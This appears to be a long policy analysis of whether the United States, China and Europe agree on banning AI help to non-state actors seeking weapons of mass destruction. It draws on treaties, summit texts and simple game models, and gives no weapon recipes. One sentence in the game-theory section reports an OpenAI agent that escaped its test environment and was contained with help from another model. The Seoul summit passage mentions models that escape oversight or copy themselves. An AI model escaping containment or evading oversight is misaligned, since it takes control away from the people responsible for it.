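# Help with weapons of mass destruction as an AI red line: how far the United States, China and Europe agree

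## The claim and how to test it

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may do with it, that the parties say nobody may ever cross, whatever the benefit. Scientists, officials and companies have proposed many. One would forbid systems that copy themselves without human approval. It appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists from China and the West issued in 2024. Another would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. A third would forbid AI systems from helping terrorists and other outsiders obtain biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Many officials and scientists think rival powers can agree on this third limit more easily than on anything else.

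The United States and China are the rivals that matter most. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a 2026 collection from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kyle Chan points out that American and Chinese laboratories build and run the vast majority of the world's top models. Policy writers call the most capable general models of a given time frontier models. Laboratories in the European Union build few of them, but the EU writes some of the strictest rules for them.

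Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which policy papers often abbreviate as CBRN. Weapons assistance means an AI system helping a person or group make, obtain or use such a weapon. A non-state actor is a terrorist group, a criminal network or an individual who does not act for a government. The proposed red line covers only weapons assistance to non-state actors. Much of its appeal comes from not restricting any government's own arsenal or military use of AI.

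### How an AI model might help a weapon-maker

A weapon of mass destruction takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and private groups have rarely had all of these at once. A general AI model can supply some of the knowledge. Unlike a textbook, it can answer follow-up questions, adapt an explanation to someone without training and work through a plan with its user. Chan worries most about biology, where a model without adequate safeguards might guide people who lack expertise from first plans to manufacture. Other AI tools produce genetic sequences instead of text. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research institute RAND, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that researchers hope such tools will speed up the search for cures, but that the same ability could help someone who wants a more dangerous organism. Scientists have already used trained models to design entirely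 new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio Weapons* (2024), an early argument for US-Chinese talks, said that biological design tools lower the barrier to entry and raise the worst harm that a skilled misuser could do.

How much any of this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with existing tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides none. In March 2024 the Diplomat article cited RAND analyses in which chat models gave unskilled people little more help than the internet, and it added that such people would lack the hands-on laboratory skill that takes years to acquire. Those results describe an older generation of models, which have improved a great deal since. The point about laboratory skill remains more relevant,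 because a design must still be turned into physical material. The newsletter ChinaTalk counts the companies that make DNA to order among the few chokepoints in that process. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection lasts only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can remove its safeguards and work without the developer's knowledge. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, thinks that the US-Chinese race has led both countries to neglect this danger.

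### The claim and its three parts

The strongest form of the argument is that a terrorist group with a biological weapon threatens Beijing, Washington and Brussels alike, and that a ban on AI help to such a group would not take a weapon or military advantage from any government. Each government also needs the others to join, since a group that gets no answer from one country's models will try whichever country's models are least strict. Ryan Hass and Chan call this "safety arbitrage" in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview that Brookings published shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Chan responded to those who think the two countries are too hostile to cooperate on this by saying that it "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests".

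Others made the same case around the summit. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Tech Policy Press article, urged the Trump administration to "seek common ground with China" so that AI models would not help bad actors acquire biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks. Two months later a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), said that "almost no government dissents" on AI help with biological and chemical weapons. In September, Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had listed biological weapons in non-state hands among the subjects for shared protocols.

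These writers mostly name biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons appear now and then, radiological ones hardly ever. They also run together three propositions that can come apart:

1. The powers share an interest in the limit.
2. The powers have agreed on the limit.
3. The powers agree on it more than on any other limit for AI.

Experts on both sides support the first. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, conclude that neither country would benefit if small groups gained biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, says the subject is easier than most because the two governments would be limiting third parties, not each other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative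 (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which calls on the international community to treat preventing non-state misuse of biology as a shared priority. All of these experts work outside government, though, and governments can have an interest for years without acting on it.

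The second proposition requires more than the first. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis separates two steps: the parties must first see the same threat, and then they must all agree that it needs an answer. In August 2026 he doubted that China and Russia were willing to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more hopeful. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals into talks. It may well be, but agreeing to talk is far from agreeing on a limit. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that little came of the first meeting on AI between American and Chinese officials,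 in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Singer thinks that China has since come to take the extreme risks seriously. Even so, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, warns against expecting quick results in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He observes that hardly any reasonable person would hand control of nuclear weapons to a computer, yet no agreement with the Chinese government is easy to reach.

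The third proposition is a comparison, but its advocates seldom make it. MacCarthy and Schonander put weapons and cyberattacks in the same sentence. Thomas Friedman's New York Times column, republished by Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), bases its case for joint guardrails almost entirely on cyberattacks and mentions biological weapons only in a list of the planet's troubles. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua, calls misuse by non-state actors "perhaps most promising" for early cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, but the same article describes protecting children and the effects of AI on jobs as possibly the "easiest place" for the two governments to show goodwill. Chan clearly expects neither side to accept binding limits on military AI, which puts weapons assistance ahead of military limits but leaves open how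 it compares with cyberattacks.

### Four tests of substance

The word "agreement" covers two very different situations. In a declaratory agreement the parties say the same thing, but nobody has to do anything because of it. A substantive agreement meets four tests:

1. Common text: all sides accept the same words.
2. Threshold: the words specify what counts as help.
3. Duty: someone must act, or must forgo something.
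4. Check: others can see whether the party with the duty keeps it.

Campaigners for red lines ask for much the same. The signatories of *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and want all providers of advanced AI to be accountable to shared thresholds.

Common text is often missing, because leaders can finish a meeting without a joint document and leave each government to publish its own account, or readout. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the differing readouts of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the Chinese readout, the two countries would continue to talk and could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the American readout, the Trump administration announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI, and a communication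 channel for incidents. In November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent reported an understanding on human control of military decisions that did not appear in any written statement. Who drafts the text also matters. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept a passive place in risk frameworks that Washington defines alone.

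The threshold is the hardest part to draft, because even a school chemistry lesson in some sense helps a future poisoner. A usable threshold has to specify how much uplift is too much, for whom (a novice or a trained chemist), and compared with which existing tools. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* still lists better thresholds as future work. The Forbes article reports that governments are converging on roughly 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training as the point at which a model deserves special scrutiny. That number determines which models to examine, but not what to forbid them to do. The ChinaTalk article gives a better idea of what a threshold looks like, in the related field of DNA orders. The United States and China would agree on which orders companies must screen, what sequence lengths count, which pathogens trigger a review and what a company must find out about its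 customer.

The November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons created no new duty, because neither side had to change anything. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither side's policy depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. A duty does not require a treaty, however. ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent cooperation, where each side acts only if the other does, from demonstrated cooperation, where each side takes a step it already wants to take and shows the other the evidence. Two national laws that put the same obligation on each country's developers would pass the duty test, even if neither government had promised the other anything.

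A check requires only that other parties can see a breach, whether or not they can punish it. Even that is difficult here. Michael O'Hanlon, also replying to Chan, notes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that helps inspectors of traditional weapons, and that governments have never managed to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Modest checks are still possible. ChinaTalk suggests that each country could report how many DNA orders its companies screen every year.

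The invented sentence "AI must not help terrorists build weapons" shows how the tests work. Washington, Beijing and Brussels could all easily sign it, so it could pass the first test. It fails the second because "help" might mean a definition or a full set of instructions, "weapons" includes rifles, and governments have disagreed for decades over who is a terrorist. It fails the third because its subject is AI, which cannot make commitments, and it requires nothing of any developer, cloud company or ministry. It fails the fourth because nobody has to report to anybody, so every signatory could go on affirming the sentence even after a model had given a terrorist serious help.

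Suppose a second draft obliges each government to make its developers test frontier models before release, withhold any model that gives an untrained person a stated amount of uplift towards a biological weapon, and share the results with the other parties. This draft addresses all four tests but is far harder to sign. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a duty to withhold would fall most heavily on countries that favour open release. MacCarthy and Schonander report that China's models are almost all open, and they expect Beijing to see pressure on them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also promotes open models. Sharing the results is also risky. Singer advises both sides against revealing how they prompt models to give up sensitive data, or what specialist biological knowledge they have fed into them, because a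 careless check could spread the knowledge that the red line is meant to contain. Chan's proposal of nonbinding guidelines with shared definitions of high-risk uses falls between the two drafts. It would give the parties a common text and perhaps a threshold, but would impose no duties.

### The evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the three propositions, and each can show something different.

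- Theory and earlier weapons treaties can show why rivals might want the same limit and what made past bargains last, though not that a bargain on AI exists.
- Summit declarations and United Nations texts show which words a large number of governments will accept at the same time.
- The official record between Washington and Beijing shows whether the two leading AI powers have got from similar words to shared ones.
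- American, Chinese and European policies show what each power already requires of its own developers, whatever the others do.
- Unofficial dialogues, also called Track II, are talks between experts who do not speak for their governments; they show how precise a limit specialists from rival countries can accept when no state has to keep it.
- Developers' published rules, and independent tests of their models, show whether models on each side in fact refuse to help.
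- A comparison with other candidate red lines, such as those on cyberattacks and military AI, is the only way to judge the third proposition, and it also brings out which dangers a limit on weapons assistance would leave untouched.

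## Why rivals might share this interest: theory and earlier weapons treaties

### A weapon in a third party's hands

The core of the argument from interest is that limiting weapons assistance to non-state actors does not require governments to give up tools they use on each other, something they rarely do. In Axios' early 2024 article *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Washington and Beijing may well use malware on each other, but that neither wants "random people on the street doing it". Governments would give up more by restraining military AI. In a scenario on lethal autonomous weapons from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game theory scenarios, each side does best if it accelerates while the other sincerely holds back, and worst if it holds back while the other quietly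 accelerates. A government gains no such advantage when its companies' models help terrorists, and a contagious pathogen could reach its own cities.

Chinese writers reason the same way. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and less as technological competitors. In *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, Zhu (2026) quotes Fred Teng, a lobbyist for better relations, who calls cooperation "responsible self-protection". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency as a recent case of rivals managing a risk that neither could handle alone.

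The claim that no power gains from a third party's weapon has exceptions. Governments have armed militant groups, and a government that sponsors one may not look closely at what the group is learning. Even without a sponsor, two governments that want the same result can each prefer that the other adopt the safeguards, which cost money, irritate honest researchers and may send customers to a less cautious competitor.

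### Three small games

Suppose countries A and B each have a developer whose model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Each country either safeguards its model, which adds 2 to its losses, or leaves it unguarded. Unguarded models lead to harm, and the three games below differ only in who suffers it. The table gives A's losses, so lower is better. B's losses are the same with the roles reversed. All the numbers are invented.

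| Game | Both safeguard | Only A safeguards | Only B safeguards | Neither safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own harm | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Spillover | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In the own-harm game, a model without safeguards harms only the country that built it. Each country loses 10 without safeguards and 2 with them, whatever the other does, so both adopt them. A treaty adds little here except a chance to compare methods. If the real world looks like this, similar rules in the United States, China and the EU are evidence that each government is being prudent at home, not that they have agreed on anything.

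In the spillover game, each country loses 1.5 for every unguarded model, whoever built it, and loses 2 if it safeguards its own. If B safeguards, A loses 2 by doing the same and 1.5 by not. If B does not safeguard, A loses 3.5 with safeguards (2, plus 1.5 from B's model) and 3 without. A therefore loses 0.5 less by leaving its model unguarded, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither safeguards, and each loses 3 when both could have lost 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same structure for two governments choosing whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. Each government does best by advancing alone, next best if both pause, worse if both advance, and worst if it pauses alone. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

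In the spillover game, a promise to cooperate is not enough, because each side gains 0.5 by breaking it. A penalty larger than 0.5 solves the problem if it is certain to be applied, but if half of all breaches go unnoticed, it has to exceed 1. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that each country will spend no more on verification than it gains from cooperation, which is only 1 in the spillover game.

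Cheaper safeguards would also work. If their cost fell from 2 to 1, each country would safeguard without a treaty, since 1 is less than the 1.5 it loses from its own unguarded model. A leading country can lower the cost by sharing safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. These were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Methods for testing an AI model for weapons knowledge may be harder to share because, they warn, such testing involves sensitive security information that could leak to the partner.

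In the weakest-link game, each country loses 3 if there is an unguarded model anywhere, and a second unguarded model adds nothing to that loss. If B safeguards, A loses 2 by safeguarding too and 3 by not doing so. If B does not, A loses 5 with safeguards and 3 without. A therefore does best by matching B. If A thinks B will safeguard with probability *p*, A expects to lose 2 + 3(1 − *p*) with safeguards and is certain to lose 3 without them, so A should safeguard only if *p* is above two thirds.

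Nobody has to punish a breach in this game, because a country that abandons its safeguards while the other keeps them raises its own loss from 2 to 3. But each country needs confidence that the other will keep its safeguards. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices as one, while it classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) examines games in which the smallest contribution sets everyone's result. It suggests that players can overcome their distrust if each can commit beforehand to a rule for responding to the other, and the rule that stands out is to match the lowest contribution. Governments have no self-executing contracts, but the contingent cooperation that ChinaTalk proposes, in which each side acts only if the other does, comes fairly close.

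Open-weight models seem to fit the weakest-link game. Once one capable model is public and users can strip out its safeguards, a terrorist does not need another. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, published a similar argument about AI models for biology, saying that the risks belong to no single state and that anyone who intends harm could exploit them. Cooperation also gets harder with more players. If A thinks China and Europe each have an 80 percent chance of safeguarding, and that their choices are independent, it should expect both to do so only 64 percent of the time. That is just short of the two thirds A needs, so A leaves its own model unguarded. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, doubts that a bilateral deal is enough to prevent safety arbitrage.

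Not everyone accepts this picture. Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese contributors who answered Chan, thinks AI-assisted biological design is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials are easy to obtain across borders. If so, the same model would harm some countries much more than others, which makes the situation somewhat more like the own-harm game. He also opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. His point about oversight seems right for a toxin that stays where someone releases it, but much less so for a contagious disease. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree more with the proposed solution than with the account of the problem. They want American and Chinese officials to discuss weapons misuse but not open-source policy.

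The costs of safeguarding are probably unequal as well. A company that sells access to its model can add a filter, while one that gives the model away may have to withhold it altogether. If B's cost in the weakest-link game were 3.5 instead of 2, B would prefer to lose 3 even if it were certain that A would safeguard, so reassurance would not change its choice. A could still pay B to join. B would need more than 0.5, and A would give up to 1, because B's participation cuts A's loss from 3 to 2. Relief from export controls, which Chinese officials have asked for in talks on AI risk, is one possible form of payment. But trade in AI is itself an area of rivalry. Xiao describes how the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led to accusations in Washington that Chinese firms had copied capabilities from American models, and then to talk of sanctions. She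 also notes that an open model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, reportedly helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. None of the three games includes benefits of that kind.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: two rivals bind the rest

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons in the 1960s. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that without international controls a successor might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed nations by the 1970s (Alberque 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). The two governments responded by drafting the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) together. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

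Their bargain centred on West Germany. Washington was promoting the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allies. It would have given West Germany a greater voice in nuclear decisions while steering it away from a bomb of its own. Moscow saw the fleet as a step towards a West German bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the US-Soviet settlement of this dispute, between 1964 and 1966, as the often overlooked deal that made the treaty possible. Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit* shows from Soviet records that the two governments took three years just to agree on what proliferation meant. The final wording bars nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The two governments put a joint draft before the disarmament conference in Geneva in January 1967 with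 the article on verification still blank.

Both sides made concessions. The United States gave up the right to hand control of its weapons to allies, though allies could still host them and take part in planning. The Soviet Union, in Alberque's account, dropped its larger aim of weakening NATO in return for guarantees that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. Neither had to give up any warheads, because the treaty's disarmament clause, Article VI, commits the parties only to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which Gibbons (2021) calls a "watered down" answer to states that had wanted more. Among those states was Romania, whose leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, complained to Leonid Brezhnev that the treaty would put a wolf in charge of the sheep. China's leaders, who had tested their first bomb in 1964, saw the treaty as an attack on their legitimacy and a way to make US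 and Soviet dominance official. China did not join until 1992, and this history is part of the background to Chinese experts' current objections to risk frameworks that Washington defines alone.

The treaty's limits on states without nuclear weapons worked fairly well. Those states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. American intelligence once warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to develop nuclear weapons. National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts five that did so after the treaty, one of which, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. The Archive concedes that the treaty's share in this is open to debate. *Durable institution under fire* adds that more than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons and nine now have them. The nuclear powers' own promise to pursue disarmament did less. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation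 talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives a world total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian, and reports that New START, the treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation. *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), reviews work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think the superpowers colluded both to share the burden of enforcement and to stop either from exploiting the other's restraint. In this account, as in the spillover game, each side feared holding back its allies while the rival armed its own. Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, puts more weight on Moscow's fear of West Germany and on the two arsenals reaching rough parity. He also argues that both capitals put Cold War strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted.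 Another reviewer, Hal Brands, gives the example of President Carter's defence secretary, who said openly that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme for the time being. If Nuti is right, the shared interest depended on the conditions of one decade and fear of one country, and it would be unwise to expect it to recur with AI just because the aim is again to keep weapons from others.

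Later events also weaken the assumption that rivals will keep opposing the same third party. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and backed UN sanctions on North Korea. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia came to depend on both countries for arms in its war against Ukraine and then resisted pressure on them. China moved in the same direction, calling for sanctions relief for North Korea and protecting Iran in international forums. The United States contributed to the decline in cooperation by leaving the Iran deal in 2018.

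The parties have even come to dispute what the agreed words mean. In 2014 Russia began accusing NATO of breaking Articles I and II through the arrangements that the 1966 compromise had deliberately left room for. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, notes that the subject had attracted little attention until the Cold War order collapsed. The treaty's last three periodic reviews have failed. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 and that Russia objected to the text in 2022. In May 2026 a dispute between the United States and Iran prevented agreement. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025. Even so,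 191 states remain in the treaty and it is still legally in force, according to the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

### The Biological Weapons Convention: a promise without a check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer in subject to the AI question. In August 1971 Washington and Moscow again presented identical drafts, this time renouncing a weapon of their own. Parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and never to help anyone else do so.

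The Biological Weapons Convention required little of the United States. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, partly because nuclear weapons deterred an attack, so the treaty made his decision legally binding. The Soviet Union also signed, but shortly afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of an expanded weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave other parties no right to inspect. They could only consult, or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Defectors revealed the scale of the programme after 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

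Negotiators then spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheating and would expose the secrets of its companies and its biological defences. O'Hanlon's conclusion that verification has proved elusive is still true, though the Trump administration now wants to use AI to verify compliance.

The Soviet breach fits the spillover game better than any other precedent because a government that expected not to be caught broke a promise that carried no penalty. It also shows how hard it is to police a limit that depends on purpose. A laboratory can grow the same bacterium for a vaccine or a weapon, and a model can give the same answer to a doctor or a poisoner. But Moscow cheated to arm itself, and the proposed AI red line does not restrict governments' own arsenals. A government would have a comparable reason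 to cheat on the red line only if it wanted terrorists to be armed, or cared more about saving money on safeguards than about stopping them. The second motive is more likely, and a government could act on it without secret laboratories.

### Resolution 1540: a duty that binds everyone

The Security Council came closest to the AI red line with Resolution 1540, which all fifteen members supported in April 2004, two months after Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids every state to give any support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against assisting or financing them, and to control materials, borders and exports. It does not list radiological weapons.

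The Council acted under its power to bind all UN members, so the duty reached countries that had never joined the weapons treaties. The rivals could agree on a common duty because they aimed it entirely at outsiders. The five permanent members gave up almost nothing of military value, since the resolution does not restrict their own weapons and explicitly preserves existing treaty rights and obligations. However, China made the sponsors drop a reference to intercepting shipments, so the consensus did not extend to interception.

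Governments have carried out the resolution unevenly. Most have reported to the committee the Council set up, many have passed new laws, and the committee's mandate runs until 2032. But the committee cannot inspect states or punish them. Each state decides what counts as "appropriate" and "effective" control, so a government can report a law it barely enforces. On the four tests, the resolution has a common text and a duty, but its threshold is somewhat vague and its check consists mostly of paperwork.

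Resolution 1540 probably does not already contain the AI red line, although it forbids assistance to the people the red line concerns. The ban on assistance fits an accomplice who knows what he is doing. It does not obviously cover a developer whose model answers a stranger's question, or who published the model's parameters a year earlier. Governments could interpret their duty to control sensitive technology to cover such a developer, but the resolution does not specify how capable a model must be before that duty applies.

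### Where the analogies give out

The nuclear regime worked best where it could track physical material. Zheng lists strict control of materials as one of its three pillars, along with export and security obligations on states and a strong shared norm against nuclear terrorism. He thinks AI has no equivalent to material control, because models are cheap, easy to copy and mostly in private hands. This goes too far for biology, where governments can control DNA orders and laboratory access much as they control other sensitive goods. But it does apply to the models themselves, which are what a limit on weapons assistance would restrict.

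The games also assume that governments make the choice. Sullivan points out that in the United States, private companies drive AI development and compete with one another. A company pays for all of its safeguards but bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster. In the own-harm game, the country loses 10 in an attack, but a company that loses only 1 will not spend 2 to prevent it. The company will adopt safeguards only if the government requires them. Two governments can therefore have identical interests and still not get safeguards in both countries, because one of them does not regulate.

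Nobody knows the real numbers, and they will change as models improve. In the spillover game, if the harm that each unguarded model does to each country is below 1, safeguards are not worth their cost of 2 even if both countries adopt them. If the harm is above 2, each country adopts safeguards for its own sake. The two countries need an enforceable treaty only if the harm is between 1 and 2. If models become steadily more dangerous, the need for such a treaty could appear and then pass, provided that neither country suffers a disaster first. Governments that disagree about how much uplift models provide would also disagree about which range they are in. Sullivan contrasts this uncertainty with nuclear arms control, where negotiators "basically knew" what they were dealing with.

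## What summit declarations and United Nations texts say

Since 2023 governments have issued a series of joint texts on the dangers of advanced AI, most of them for summits. These texts are the best evidence on the first of the four tests, common text, because anyone can compare their wording with the list of governments that accepted them. They provide much less evidence on threshold, duty and check, because nearly everything in them is voluntary.

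### Bletchley and Seoul: from biotechnology to weapons

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and that they were especially concerned about "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The declaration does not mention weapons. Diplomats would probably have thought of biological weapons on reading "biotechnology", but the word also covers careless experiments, and it leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The governments resolved to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances.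 The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies in which the EU takes part and China does not, had been more direct two days earlier. They issued a voluntary code of conduct asking companies that build advanced AI to look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including ways AI might lower the barriers for non-state actors. The code came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which has since faded from the leaders' agenda. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that officials updated the process's reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not refer to it in their texts at Évian a month later.

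The second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts on successive days. In the first, a leaders' declaration, the participants in the AI Seoul Summit (2024) supported new national AI safety institutes and noted a set of voluntary safety pledges by companies. Its paragraphs on developers and institutes do not mention any weapon. An annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the leaders' group as ten countries and the EU, which did not include China.

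The second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), has the most specific wording on weapons assistance of any summit declaration on AI safety. In it, ministers of 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. They tied this to existing law, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540.

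Even so, the ministers only described how to assess a model and did not prohibit anything. The assessment assumes that the model has no safeguards, so a developer could still release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. "Meaningfully" implies some threshold, but the ministers did not settle how much help is meaningful or for whom. The passage leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. The ministers also did not rank weapons assistance above other dangers. In the next paragraph they recognised equally severe risks from models that escape human oversight or copy themselves without permission, although they had no treaties to cite for self-copying models as they did for weapons.

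They did plan to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which risks become severe and to define the capabilities that could cause them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

The list of signatories to the Seoul ministers' statement omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which are on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The UK government's announcement at the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives the same signatories as the statement. They include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so the weapons wording was acceptable to countries beyond Washington's closest allies.

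### Paris and New Delhi: weapons disappear

The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025. The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of its statement, and China is among them. The statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, but it sets no threshold and does not mention weapons or non-state actors. On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on the risks to "information integrity". The statement includes none of the proposals that ministers had hoped to develop.

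The United States and Britain refused to sign. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation". The declaration had no wording on weapons, so his objection is very unlikely to have been about them.

A year later, the United States, China and the EU again supported the same declaration, this time from the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February. One published list of supporters has 87 countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days of the summit. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention the word "weapon". Negotiators recognised the importance of security in AI systems and recommended "industry-led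 voluntary measures", but did not identify any danger that those measures should prevent. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India widened the summits' earlier focus on frontier risks to include economic growth, inclusion and sustainability. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) explains the EU's support in the same terms, quoting a line about sharing AI's benefits with humanity.

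### The United Nations: between two committees

The UN General Assembly deals with military AI mainly in its First Committee, on disarmament, and with civilian AI mainly as a question of development. Help from AI to non-state actors seeking weapons does not fit well in either place, because a civilian product contributes to a weapon without an army being involved. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats such help, for all four kinds of weapon, as one of the risks that civilian AI poses to international security.

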